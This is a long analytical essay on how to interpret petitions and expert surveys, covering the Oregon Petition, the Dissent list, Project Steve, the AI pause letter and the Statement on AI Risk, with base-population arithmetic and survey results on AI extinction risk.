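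Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems could soon speed up AI progress so much that years of advances would take months. Better systems would do more of the research, and that research would produce still better systems. They also list four things that might interrupt this loop: new ideas get harder to find, computing power and data are limited, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, such as training a large model, take time.

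They address the first of these obstacles with a calculation that readers can check. It depends on *r*, which compares how strongly research effort drives progress with how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research average about 1.4. From this they calculate that each doubling of software quality would make progress 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after roughly a year and a half.

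Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain. In two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1, so progress there might fade instead. The estimates of *r* may be too high because computing power was growing quickly when past gains were made, but they also leave out some kinds of improvement, which would make them too low. If useful experiments require increasing computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone couldn't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say more data are needed to settle this.

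An economist who thinks the estimate of *r* is wrong can substitute another and see what follows. Nobody can test the Statement on AI Risk this way, because its signers gave no reasons. The paper's argument would be just as good if it had been published anonymously, but the statement would attract little interest without its signatures.

Famous names still matter to most readers of the paper, who can't judge an estimate of *r* any better than a novice in 1931 could judge an objection to relativity. Some of the 22 authors may also have weighed up the paper, as Rosman did the letter, and disagreed with parts of it. The paper calls for urgent preparation, including requirements for companies to report how far they have automated research, but it gives no probability that an explosion will happen. It mentions human extinction only as an extreme result of losing control over AI systems, again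 without a probability. To find out how likely these researchers think extinction is, someone would have to ask them for a number, as surveys do.

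## How many people could have signed?

The number of signatures a sponsor reports means little until a reader can compare it with the base population, everyone who was eligible to sign. Critics of the Oregon Petition and the Dissent list have often made this comparison and found very small percentages. The percentages stay small after any reasonable correction, but the calculations are rough, and critics sometimes draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

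### 31,487 out of 10.6 million

Brian Angliss worked out the usual figure for the Oregon Petition on the blog Scholars and Rogues (2009). He accepted the organisers' own rule that anyone with a bachelor's degree in one of their listed fields is a scientist. From US Department of Education tables he added up the graduates in those fields since the academic year 1970–71, with a correction for people who hold more than one degree. His total was just over 10.6 million, so the share who signed is

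31,487 / 10,600,000 = 0.00297, or about 0.3%.

That is one eligible graduate in 337. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project* repeats the calculation and gives 0.29%, apparently by dropping the last digits instead of rounding.

Readers can check most of the 10.6 million against tables from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the department's statistical agency. The first two rows below sum the yearly figures in NCES's *Bachelor's, master's, and doctor's degrees conferred by degree-granting institutions* (2009), with one missing year taken from NCES's *Digest of Education Statistics* (2008). The next two rows come from the *Digest* alone, which gives figures only for every fifth year before 1995–96, so they include some interpolated values.

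| Bachelor's degrees, 1970–71 to 2006–07 | Number |
|---|---|
| Biology, mathematics and physical sciences | 3.15 million |
| Computing and engineering | 3.73 million |
| Agriculture and natural resources | about 0.7 million |
| Health professions | about 2.5 million |
| **Total** | **about 10 million** |

Medical degrees, which these tables leave out, may account for much of the remaining half-million. The health row is the doubtful one because it includes nurses, whereas the organisers' list of fields mentions only medicine and medical science. Angliss probably counted the health degrees, because it is hard to get near 10.6 million without them. Excluding them gives a base population of about 7.6 million and a share of 0.4%.

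Angliss called his total conservative because it omits everyone who graduated before 1970. He mentions 242,000 biology graduates from the two decades before that, many of them still alive and eligible. But his total also includes graduates who have since died or left the country. Neither correction would bring the share near 1%.

Scholars and Rogues' *Federal employment data also shows OISM's climate change-denying Petition Project* (2015) used a different base population. About 7.2 million people worked in the petition's fields in 2013. The signatures equal 0.44% of that number, or 0.41% if half a million professors are added. This comparison is worse than the first, because signers needed a degree, not a job. Many of the signers the blog could trace had retired, so they count among the signatures but not among the 7.2 million. The 7.2 million also excludes people who could have signed but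 work in other fields, such as someone with a chemistry degree who went into banking.

Roughly 2,400 signers had physics degrees, equal to 14% of the people whom the government counted as working physicists. This percentage overstates the share of physicists who signed, because it compares people with physics degrees to people employed as physicists. Adding physics professors, whom the government counts as teachers, lowers the figure to 7.6%. Even that larger count leaves out most people with physics degrees, who work in other occupations.

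Angliss also compared the signers in the most relevant fields with the membership of professional societies. In 2009 the petition's 341 meteorologists equaled 2.4% of the American Meteorological Society, and its 152 climatologists and atmospheric scientists equaled 2.1% of the American Geophysical Union's members in atmospheric science. The figure was 1.2% for oceanographers and 0.4% for hydrologists. A later post, Scholars and Rogues (2015), put the signers in atmospheric science at 5.9% of the Meteorological Society, then halved the figure to 2.9% because only about half seemed to be members.

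Most of these shares are several times the headline 0.3%, so a larger share of people who study the weather seems to have signed than of science graduates in general. Critics who quote the 0.3% seldom mention this. The difference may reflect who received the petition rather than greater scepticism about warming among meteorologists. Robinson sent his packets to people in a directory of researchers, so a working meteorologist was probably much more likely to receive one than an engineer who had left science in 1975.

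Angliss was less careful with the other side's numbers. About 2,000 people wrote or reviewed the IPCC's 2007 volume on the physical science of climate, and he compared them with about 20,000 Geophysical Union members in relevant fields. He concluded that some 10% of climate scientists had been involved, compared with less than 1% for the petition. But the IPCC's contributors came from all over the world, while he used the 20,000 to represent the United States. People who review a report also don't necessarily endorse it.

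### 105 out of 955,300

An even smaller percentage circulates for the Dissent list. According to a four-step calculation, only about 0.01% of American biologists had signed it as of 2007.

| Step | Figure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signers in 2007 | About 700 | A rounded total |
| A quarter are biologists | 175 | The quarter comes from the 514 names of early 2006 and leaves out biochemists |
| 60% live in the United States | 105 | Assumes that biologists and other signers were equally likely to live there |
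| Divide by US biological scientists | 955,300 | The National Science Foundation's figure is for 1999, and most of these people could not have signed |

Dividing 105 by 955,300 gives 0.011%, or about one in 9,100. Counting the biochemists would raise the 105 to about 126, which hardly matters.

The last and more serious weakness is that the Discovery Institute requires a doctorate or a medical professorship, and a great many of the 955,300 must have had neither. American universities awarded only about 249,000 doctorates in biology, mathematics and the physical sciences combined between 1970–71 and 1998–99, according to the NCES table. If one in five of the 955,300 had a doctorate, the share of eligible biologists who signed would be about 0.055%, five times the usual figure. That is still only one in 1,800, but a critic who quotes "0.01%" as a measurement claims too much.

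Worldwide figures are less reliable. Denis Alexander and Ronald Numbers, in a 2010 book on biology and ideology, put 700 signers at less than 0.023% of the world's scientists, which implies about three million scientists. *A whole thousand!*, on Freethought Blogs, puts a thousand signers at 0.01% of scientists with PhDs, based on a guess that there are about ten million. These estimates can hardly both be right, because the number of scientists with PhDs can't exceed the total number of scientists.

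### The people who did not sign

The same blog post makes the most common mistake about base populations, which is to count everyone who didn't sign as disagreeing with the petition. David Klinghoffer of the Discovery Institute had called the thousand names "the tip of a vast iceberg" and suggested multiplying them by ten or a hundred. The blogger accepted the hundred for the sake of argument, which made the dissenters 1% of scientists, and concluded that the other 99% agree that evolution is well supported. Nearly all of them do agree, but this calculation doesn't show it, because nobody had asked most of them.

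The share of people who sign a petition depends on how many agree with it, how many of those hear about it, and how many of those choose to sign. Suppose half of all biologists doubted that natural selection explains life's complexity, one in 500 of the doubters heard about the Dissent list, and one in ten of those signed. The list would then include 0.01% of biologists. It would include the same share if only 0.1% of biologists had doubts, half of the doubters heard about it, and one in five of those signed.

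In autumn 2005, while a federal court in Pennsylvania was hearing a case about intelligent design in Dover's schools, an archaeologist named R. Joe Brandon started a petition to answer the Dissent list, which then had about 400 names. Signers of his statement, "A Scientific Support for Darwinism", said that intelligent design is not science and that public schools should not teach it as science. He had no funding and no help from any scientific society, only email and word of mouth. He aimed to get 400 names in four hours. He got 325, kept going for four days, and finished with 7,733.

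Brandon counted 5,309 signers who worked in biology, ecology, genetics, anthropology or archaeology. Even if all of them were American biologists, they would be less than 0.6% of the 955,300. If not signing a statement meant opposing it, Brandon's petition would show that more than 99% of American biologists reject his pro-evolution statement, and the Dissent list would show that more than 99.9% of them have no doubts about Darwin.

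The speed of Brandon's campaign is better evidence of support than the share of eligible people who signed. At one point a new name was arriving every 3.5 seconds, and several thousand more people tried to sign in the week after he stopped counting, so he was evidently nowhere near running out of supporters. The trial probably helped by putting the subject in the news. But a quick campaign with no money can reach only a small part of the people who agree with it, so many more people must have agreed than signed. Supporters' boast that his signatures came in 697,000% faster than the Discovery Institute's is rather silly, because the institute was not trying to collect its 400 names quickly and only 4,066 of Brandon's signers had PhDs.

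Robinson made the opposite mistake when he argued, as Whittenberger reports, that his very large number of signers showed that any consensus among American scientists was against man-made warming. A share of 0.3% is a good answer to that argument because it is too small to establish a majority, but it doesn't show that most scientists accept man-made warming either.

The number of people Robinson asked would be more informative than the number who were eligible. Whittenberger complains that Robinson did not publish how many cards he sent out or how many recipients wrote back to disagree. The 31,487 signers would be 63% of 50,000 recipients, a striking result even from a poorly chosen group, but only about 3% of a million. Recipients also passed packets on to colleagues, so Robinson himself may not have known how many people were asked.

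Robinson later commented on one of Angliss's 2015 articles, according to *Ever hear the one about the 31,000 scientists who reject climate change?* (2015), a post on the partisan site Daily Kos. He asked how many scientists with known credentials had signed a similar written petition affirming man-made warming. Angliss referred him to five surveys and compared the petition to a self-selected internet poll. This was the right reply, because Robinson was treating the lack of a rival list as evidence that few scientists would sign one. The ecologist William Ripple and his colleagues did organise a large list for the other side in 2019. It had about a third as many names as Robinson's, but this didn't show that scientists favoured Robinson's position by three to one.

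### A hundred scientists for every Steve

NCSE has a cleverer way to get from signers to non-signers. Let *N* be the number of scientists who would sign Project Steve's statement if people of any name could, and let *p* be the share of them whose name qualifies. The number of Steves who sign, *S*, should then be about *p* times *N*, so

*N* = *S* / *p*.

With 1,500 Steves and a *p* of 1%, the estimate is 1,500 / 0.01, or 150,000 scientists. Klinghoffer also proposed multiplying his names by as much as a hundred, but he had no reason for that number, whereas NCSE's hundred comes from the frequency of a name. Parents choose a child's name before the child has any view about evolution, so Steves ought to be close to a random sample of scientists. The method also doesn't require knowing how many scientists there are.

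The estimate requires a value for *p*, the share of potential signers with a qualifying first name. According to NCSE, US census data show that about 1.6% of males and 0.4% of females have such a name, which averages to 1% in a population that is half male. But scientists with doctorates have historically been mostly men. If 70% of the potential signers are men, *p* rises to 1.24% and the estimate falls to about 121,000.

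The proportion of Steves also varies with age. Steven and Stephen were far more popular names for American boys in the 1950s than they are now, so a group of senior professors will contain more Steves than a group of new PhDs. Many potential signers live outside the United States. NCSE accepts foreign versions of the name, including the Hungarian Istvan and the Finnish Tapani, but very few scientists in China or India have any version of it.

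| Share with a qualifying name (*p*) | Estimate from 1,500 Steves |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300,000 |
| 1% | 150,000 |
| 1.24% | 121,000 |
| 2% | 75,000 |

Sampling error adds little to this uncertainty. If 1,500 Steves are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 5% either way, so at a *p* of exactly 1% the estimate would lie between roughly 142,000 and 158,000, whereas a plausible error in *p* can double or halve the estimate.

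The formula's estimate, *S* / *p*, depends on publicity as well as opinion, so it is more of a floor than a measurement. NCSE wrote in 2003 that 220 Steves implied "at least" 22,000 scientists, because it had circulated the statement quietly and to few people. By August 2020, with 1,457 Steves, its estimate had reached 145,700. This nearly sevenfold increase came from more Steves hearing of the project, not from a matching rise in scientists' support for evolution.

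The floor is probably slightly too high, though. A scientist called Steve may sign because the joke is about him, but ignore an ordinary petition with the same text. The list also keeps the names of signers who have died, such as Stephen Hawking and Steven Weinberg, so it isn't a count of living supporters.

Even Project Steve has signatures from only a small share of the people eligible to sign. If the Freethought blogger is right that the United States has about two million PhDs in the sciences, about 20,000 of them have a qualifying name, and the 1,509 signers in December 2025 make up at most 8% of that group. This low share does not imply that the rest are creationists.

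### Counting the Steves on both lists

The uncertainty about *p* mostly disappears if someone counts the Steves on the Dissent list too. Suppose the name is equally common among potential signers on both sides. Dividing one estimate by the other then gives

(*S*₁ / *p*) / (*S*₂ / *p*) = *S*₁ / *S*₂,

and *p* cancels out. It no longer matters whether 0.5% or 2% of scientists have the name.

David Bailey compared the number of signers in core fields in a 2022 article in Science Meets Religion. Project Steve had 815. The Dissent list had 334, of whom only two were called Steve or a variant. The ratio of Steves is therefore about 400 to 1, and Bailey concluded that several hundred times as many well-qualified scientists accept evolution as dissent from it.

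Bailey's ratio is based on only two Steves. If the Discovery Institute had recruited four, he would have found about 200 to 1. Allowing for chance alone, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 110 to about 3,400. Two Steves among 334 people is 0.6%, which is compatible with NCSE's figure of 1%, as Bailey pointed out. The Dissent list is a useful check on that figure because its sponsor had no reason to favour or avoid Steves.

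NCSE, however, sought only Steves, and every news story about the project helped recruit them. The Discovery Institute spread its effort over all names, so it probably reached a smaller share of the Steves who agreed with it. If NCSE reached a share ten times as large, the ratio among all potential signers would be about 40 to 1. That tenfold correction already seems generous to the institute, and even the low end of the interval would be 11 to 1.

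The comparison measures how many people would sign each text, not exactly how many accept or reject evolution, since some biologists could sign both. But the Dissent text requires signers to agree to less, which should have made it easier to collect names. Bailey's ratio is much better evidence about scientific opinion than either list's total, because each list gives the other a point of comparison.

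### The AI lists

The Future of Life Institute let anyone sign the pause letter, so the base population was everyone with internet access, roughly five billion people. The letter's 31,810 names are about 0.0006% of that population, a
 correct but useless figure. A better comparison would divide the number of AI researchers who signed by the total number of AI researchers, but the institute has not published how many AI researchers signed.

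The mailing lists of large surveys of AI researchers give a rough proxy for the number of people who could have signed the Statement on AI Risk. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published the year before at leading AI venues. The Center for AI Safety gave no total for its statement, but The New York Times reported more than 350 signers on the day it came out. If all 350 had been on the mailing list, they would have made up less than 2% of it. The real share was lower at first, because some of the 350 were executives, philosophers or politicians, but more researchers have signed since.

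AI Impacts' 2022 survey gives a different answer. It was sent to about 4,300 authors from two conferences, and 350 is about 8% of that number. Neither survey's mailing list was compiled to count the people who could have signed. Both lists include students who had contributed to one paper and omit researchers who had not published at the surveyed conferences that year.

The Center published no conditions for signing, so there is no fixed group to count. It decided whom to approach and which signers to call "AI Scientists", and nobody could say how many people would fit its other heading, "Other Notable Figures". The first signers' names were on the statement when it came out, so they must have heard about it privately, from the Center or its contacts. A researcher who had not heard about it had no chance to sign before publication, so it would be a mistake to count her among those who refused.

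The percentage who signed is easy to calculate for a small group whose members everyone can name. For example, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement and Yann LeCun did not, so two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award endorsed it. That is quite informative about those three, but someone who wants a high percentage can usually find a group that provides it.

In 2016, NCSE announced that its list included "100% of eligible Nobel laureates", meaning Steven Weinberg and Steven Chu. It seems to have forgotten Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize and whose first name also qualifies. So NCSE miscounted an eligible population of only three people.

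The most helpful figure would be the number of people the Center for AI Safety asked to sign. If it invited 400 people and 350 accepted, the statement had the support of nearly 90% of them, though a reader would still want to know how the Center chose them. The same 350 signatures from 5,000 invitations would be an acceptance rate of only 7%. The Center could settle this by publishing how many invitations it sent before the launch, how many people declined, and how many never replied.

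## What do surveys of the same fields show?

A surveyor chooses whom to ask before knowing what they think, then reports how many disagreed and how many never replied. The Center for AI Safety did not publish those numbers. Survey results can still mislead, because people who reply may differ from those who don't and answers depend on the wording. But readers can at least estimate how large these errors might be.

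### Earth scientists on warming

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, published a survey of Earth scientists in January 2009, less than two years after Robinson began circulating his petition again. They invited 10,257 people, mostly university geoscientists and researchers at federal agencies, and 3,146 (30.7%) replied. They asked whether average global temperatures had risen from pre-1800 levels, and whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing them.

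| Group | Said human activity was a significant factor |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 82% |
| Economic geologists, who study ores and fuels | 47% (48 of 103) |
| Meteorologists | 64% (23 of 36) |
| Climate scientists with over half their recent papers on climate change | 97.4% (75 of 77) |

People often quote the 97% without mentioning that it comes from 77 specialists. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 99.7%. Two other specialists answered the question about rising temperatures but not this one, and counting both as dissenters would lower the figure only to 95%.

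The 7,111 invitees who did not respond may have held different views, but even if all of them would have answered no, about 25% of those invited would still have said yes. That assumption is far too pessimistic, since sceptics had no obvious reason to avoid a questionnaire that took under two minutes, and some well-known sceptics did take part. Counting non-signers as opponents in the same way gives the Oregon Petition only 0.3% support.

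The wording was a bigger weakness, because someone who blamed humans for a third of the warming could call them a significant factor and still think the danger exaggerated. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey ten years later with the stricter claim that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. Among the 2,780 Earth scientists who took part, agreement ranged from 91% to 100% and generally rose with expertise. Agreement among meteorologists rose from 64% on the earlier question to 91% on the stricter one.

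Myers and colleagues also independently checked which respondents were climate experts. Of the 153 they confirmed, 151 (98.7%) agreed, including everyone who had published at least 20 climate papers between 2015 and 2019.

These results contradict Seitz's claim that scientists had reached no consensus on warming. Neither survey asked whether the warming would be catastrophic or whether the Kyoto treaty was worth its cost, so the results don't contradict the petition on those points. The 39 climatologists on Robinson's list may well have been sincere, but they were a small minority of their profession.

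### What scientists think about evolution

The Pew Research Center (2015) compared the views of the American public with those of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a society whose members work in every field. It surveyed the members online in September and October 2014.

| View of humans and other living things | AAAS members, 2009 | AAAS members, 2014 | US public, 2014 |
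|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved over time | 97% | 98% | 65% |
| – through natural processes | 87% | 90% | 35% |
| – with guidance from a supreme being | 8% | 8% | 24% |
| Have always existed in their present form | 2% | 2% | 31% |

NCSE's *Views on evolution among the public and scientists*, a summary of the 2014 survey, puts the share of scientists who attribute evolution to natural processes at 87%, which is Pew's figure for 2009.

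Pew did not ask members about the Dissent text. A signatory who doubted the power of natural selection but accepted common descent would be among the 98%. The members most likely to agree with him are the 8% who see divine guidance and the 2% who reject evolution, but some of the 8% probably think God works through natural selection and wouldn't agree with him.

Even if all of them did, the doubters would make up about a tenth of the membership. That is far more than the 0.01% that critics of the Dissent often quote, which is a fair point in the Discovery Institute's favour. But it does not support the idea that scientists are divided over whether evolution happened, which is how much of the public understood the campaign's talk of a controversy.

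Survey results fit Project Steve's claim much better. Its sponsor, NCSE, says that scientists overwhelmingly accept evolution, and in Pew's survey 98% of AAAS members did, outnumbering those who rejected it by 49 to 1. Bailey's comparison of Steves gave about 400 to 1, or about 40 to 1 after a generous correction for NCSE's wider reach. The 49 and 40 are close partly by luck, since Pew asked a different question and not all its respondents were biologists, but the similarity suggests that the uncorrected 400 was too high.

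Many Americans were unaware of this agreement. According to NCSE, 28% of the public told Pew that scientists do not generally agree that humans evolved.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, the research project whose mailing lists were a rough base population for the AI statement, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. Katja Grace, Julia Sandkühler and colleagues reported the October 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each of the 2,778 respondents was given one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about future AI advances in general, another about humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the third about the next 100 years. All respondents also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

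The median answer was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the one about control. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% on the general version, above the median because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

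The successor, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, gives the main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

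| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment (general question) | 5% | 10% |
| Mean (same question) | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave at least 10% | 37.8–51.4%, depending on the question | 51%, three versions combined |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

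The median doubled, but opinion probably changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few more respondents choose the higher number. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

The spread of answers in the newer survey is more informative than its median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. At least three-quarters of the respondents gave 1% or more, which is a very high chance of losing everything, so they agree that the risk is worth taking seriously. Hanania's conclusion that "the field can't agree on anything" is therefore too strong. But even the middle half of the answers differ by up to a factor of 25, and about three-quarters of the respondents think a disaster on this scale is much less likely than not.

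According to a summary by AI Impacts, 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

Campaigners and journalists often shorten the question in a way that changes its meaning. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all" if people keep building it, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that headlines about the earlier survey gave a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered outcomes in which people survive with no say over their future. A respondent could answer 10% with those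 outcomes in mind, and the combined answer doesn't show how much of it was for extinction.

### Smaller disasters and smaller samples

Other recent surveys of AI experts asked about outcomes milder than extinction. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But financial losses above $100 billion, such as those from Hurricane Katrina in 2005, were enough to count as a catastrophe.

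The organisers recruited some of those experts by invitation and others through colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people who were invited or nominated by colleagues, 163 (20%) responded. There is no meaningful response rate for volunteers on the public form, just as there is none for the pause letter.

A still smaller poll, by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, covered 103 researchers who had worked on papers about AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% thought it not at all plausible. With so few respondents, each of the two larger figures could be off by nine points through chance alone.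 "Major risk" could also mean many things besides extinction.

### How much the silent majority could change

About 90% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not respond. A commenter on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had already raised this problem with the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. She argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and that their answers would have been different.

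Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups in 2023 and found most of them similar. This is reassuring about the traits they could look up for everyone they invited, but those don't include a researcher's opinion on extinction, so the comparison can't rule out the commenter's worry.

If researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to respond in 2024 as everyone else, they would make up about 34% of the people invited, not 51%. If they were three times as likely, they would make up 26%. Serious concern would still be common in both cases. It would be rare, at about 4%, only under the extreme assumption that no nonrespondent would have answered 10% or more.

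Selection can also skew samples in other directions. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on answers about extinction is unclear, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may be more hopeful than her colleagues or more frightened.

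An event at Harvard shows how large a selection effect can get. The organisers put a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' general question to people who had chosen to attend a public discussion of existential risk from AI. Before the discussion, the audience's median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The audience were not AI researchers and answered more than two years later, so selection explains only part of the difference. Still, a petition circulated at the event would have drawn its signatures from a group far more worried than the surveyed researchers.

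### One question, several answers

In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% when the question asked about losing control of AI, but 5% when it asked about AI advances in general. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause those outcomes and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views, and the difference probably came from the wording or from people answering in round numbers.

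In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace points out that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, and that the medians were fairly consistent, at 5% to 10% across four wordings. She is right that the headline doesn't depend on a single odd question. But under all four wordings, respondents gave the probability of a named disaster, so the results don't show how people would answer if asked in a very different way.

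AI Impacts did find that the way it asked about dates affected the answers. In 2024 respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when asked about the possibility of automating every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts says it isn't sure of the reason. The blogger Zvi headed his review of the 2023 results, in *AI Impacts Survey*, "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

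Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because someone can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about fraud. But it suggests that existential risk is less prominent in researchers' minds than surveys that ask about it imply. Even in AI Impacts' survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

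### Comparing the lists with their fields

| List | What supporters have used it to suggest | Nearest survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon Petition | Scientists have reached no consensus on warming | 98.7% of confirmed climate experts say it is mostly human-caused |
| Dissent list | Scientists are divided over Darwinian evolution | 90% of AAAS members say living things evolved through natural processes |
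| Project Steve | Scientists overwhelmingly accept evolution | 98% of AAAS members do |
| Pause letter | Experts want AI development to slow down | 34% of AI researchers prefer a slower pace, and 34% a faster one |
| Statement on AI Risk | Many experts take the risk of extinction seriously | 51% of AI researchers give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance |

Surveys give less support to the pause letter than to the statement. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. A third chose a slower pace, a third chose a faster one, and 29% chose the current pace. Only 9% chose "much slower", up from 5% a year earlier. Some who chose a slower pace might not support a complete stop, even for six months, so the letter's demand was probably a minority view among researchers. Its warning that AI could do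 profound harm had much wider support.

No large survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement, so the comparison is less direct. A researcher could estimate the risk at 10% without ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war, though it would be odd to accept that estimate and call the risk unimportant. Researchers' views on safety work are also relevant. In 2016, 47% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The figure was 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and in 2024, 72% told AI Impacts they wanted more safety research. Safety in these questions includes making systems reliable, so many who want more of it may not have extinction in mind.

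The closest question comes from Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. His sample is small, and "catastrophic" includes disasters that nearly everyone would survive, but the result is broadly consistent with the larger surveys.

The Statement on AI Risk is much closer to opinion in its field than the two dissenting petitions are to opinion in theirs. Robinson and the Discovery Institute used names from small minorities to suggest a divided profession. About half of the responding researchers share the concern for which the Center collected names, or perhaps a third after a heavy correction for non-response. Readers could not have learned this from the names, because the statement could have gathered just as many if only 2% of AI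 authors held that view.

A survey can represent a field's opinion accurately and still give a wrong forecast. With quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, at least a quarter of the respondents must be wrong by a factor of five or more, whatever the best estimate is. If it is 5%, the lowest quarter are at least five times too low and the highest quarter at least five times too high. The median might still be about right if these errors cancelled out, but researchers who read the same papers and follow the same news may well share a mistake.

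AI experts' record on easier questions is another reason for caution. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one such set soon after the survey closed. This gives little reason to trust experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, which has no precedent, though experts who underestimate the speed of progress don't necessarily underestimate that chance too.

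Expertise is also weaker evidence about AI than about warming. In a 2009 survey, agreement about warming was 82% among all Earth scientists and 97% among the most active climate specialists, who knew the measurements best. Field found a similar pattern for AI, where the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. That may only reflect who chooses to study AI safety, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry.

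## Who had reasons to sign or to stay silent?

A signature is public, so someone might sign for attention or money, or refuse for fear of losing a job. People who answer a confidential survey have no such incentives. Suppose 200 of 1,000 chemists believe a statement and 800 do not. The hypothetical rates below show how risks and rewards can affect who signs.

| Signing is | Believers who sign | Others who sign | Names on the list | Signers who believe it |
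|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 50% (100) | 5% (40) | 140 | 71% |
| Risky for a career | 10% (20) | 0.25% (2) | 22 | 91% |
| Profitable | 60% (120) | 45% (360) | 480 | 25% |

Someone who believes a statement is 10 times as likely to sign it as someone who doesn't if signing carries no risk or reward, 40 times as likely if signing is risky, and about 1.3 times as likely if signing is profitable. The signers of the longest list are therefore the least likely to believe what they signed. But even the 22 names are evidence only of what the signers believe, since a chemist may be just as willing to risk her job for a theory that is wrong.

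### Faith and fear on the Dissent list

In 2006, Chang interviewed 20 randomly chosen signers of the Dissent list and read the public statements of more than a dozen others. Many were evangelical Christians whose doubts about evolution grew out of their religious beliefs. Roger Lien, a professor of poultry science at Auburn University, had accepted evolution for much of his career before he became a Christian. He received the petition from Christian friends and said, "I stuck my name on it." Gregory Brewer, a cell biologist, also doubted that the universe is billions of years old.

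A religious motive weakens these people's signatures as evidence about biology, because someone who rejects evolution on the authority of the Bible would do so whatever the fossils showed. It doesn't give us reason to doubt that they meant what they signed. The opinions of such signers from the same churches are also correlated. But Chang did not say how many signers this describes, and most of the evangelicals also defended their doubts with scientific arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on the signer's motive.

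John West of the Discovery Institute called it "stunning hypocrisy" to ask about the signers' religion and ignore the beliefs of Darwin's defenders. He is right that both sides should be asked, since an atheist may find evolution appealing. But many religious scientists also accept evolution. Atheism can't explain the view of Kenneth Miller, a Catholic cell biologist who testified against intelligent design at the Dover trial.

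The institute pointed Chang to two signers without conservative religious beliefs. One of them, Stanley Salthe, was an atheist who had never heard of the institute when he signed. Like some of the pause letter's signers, he signed to make a point that wasn't in the text. He did it "in irritation" at evolutionary biologists, who he thought were suppressing rival ideas, and he didn't find intelligent design convincing either.

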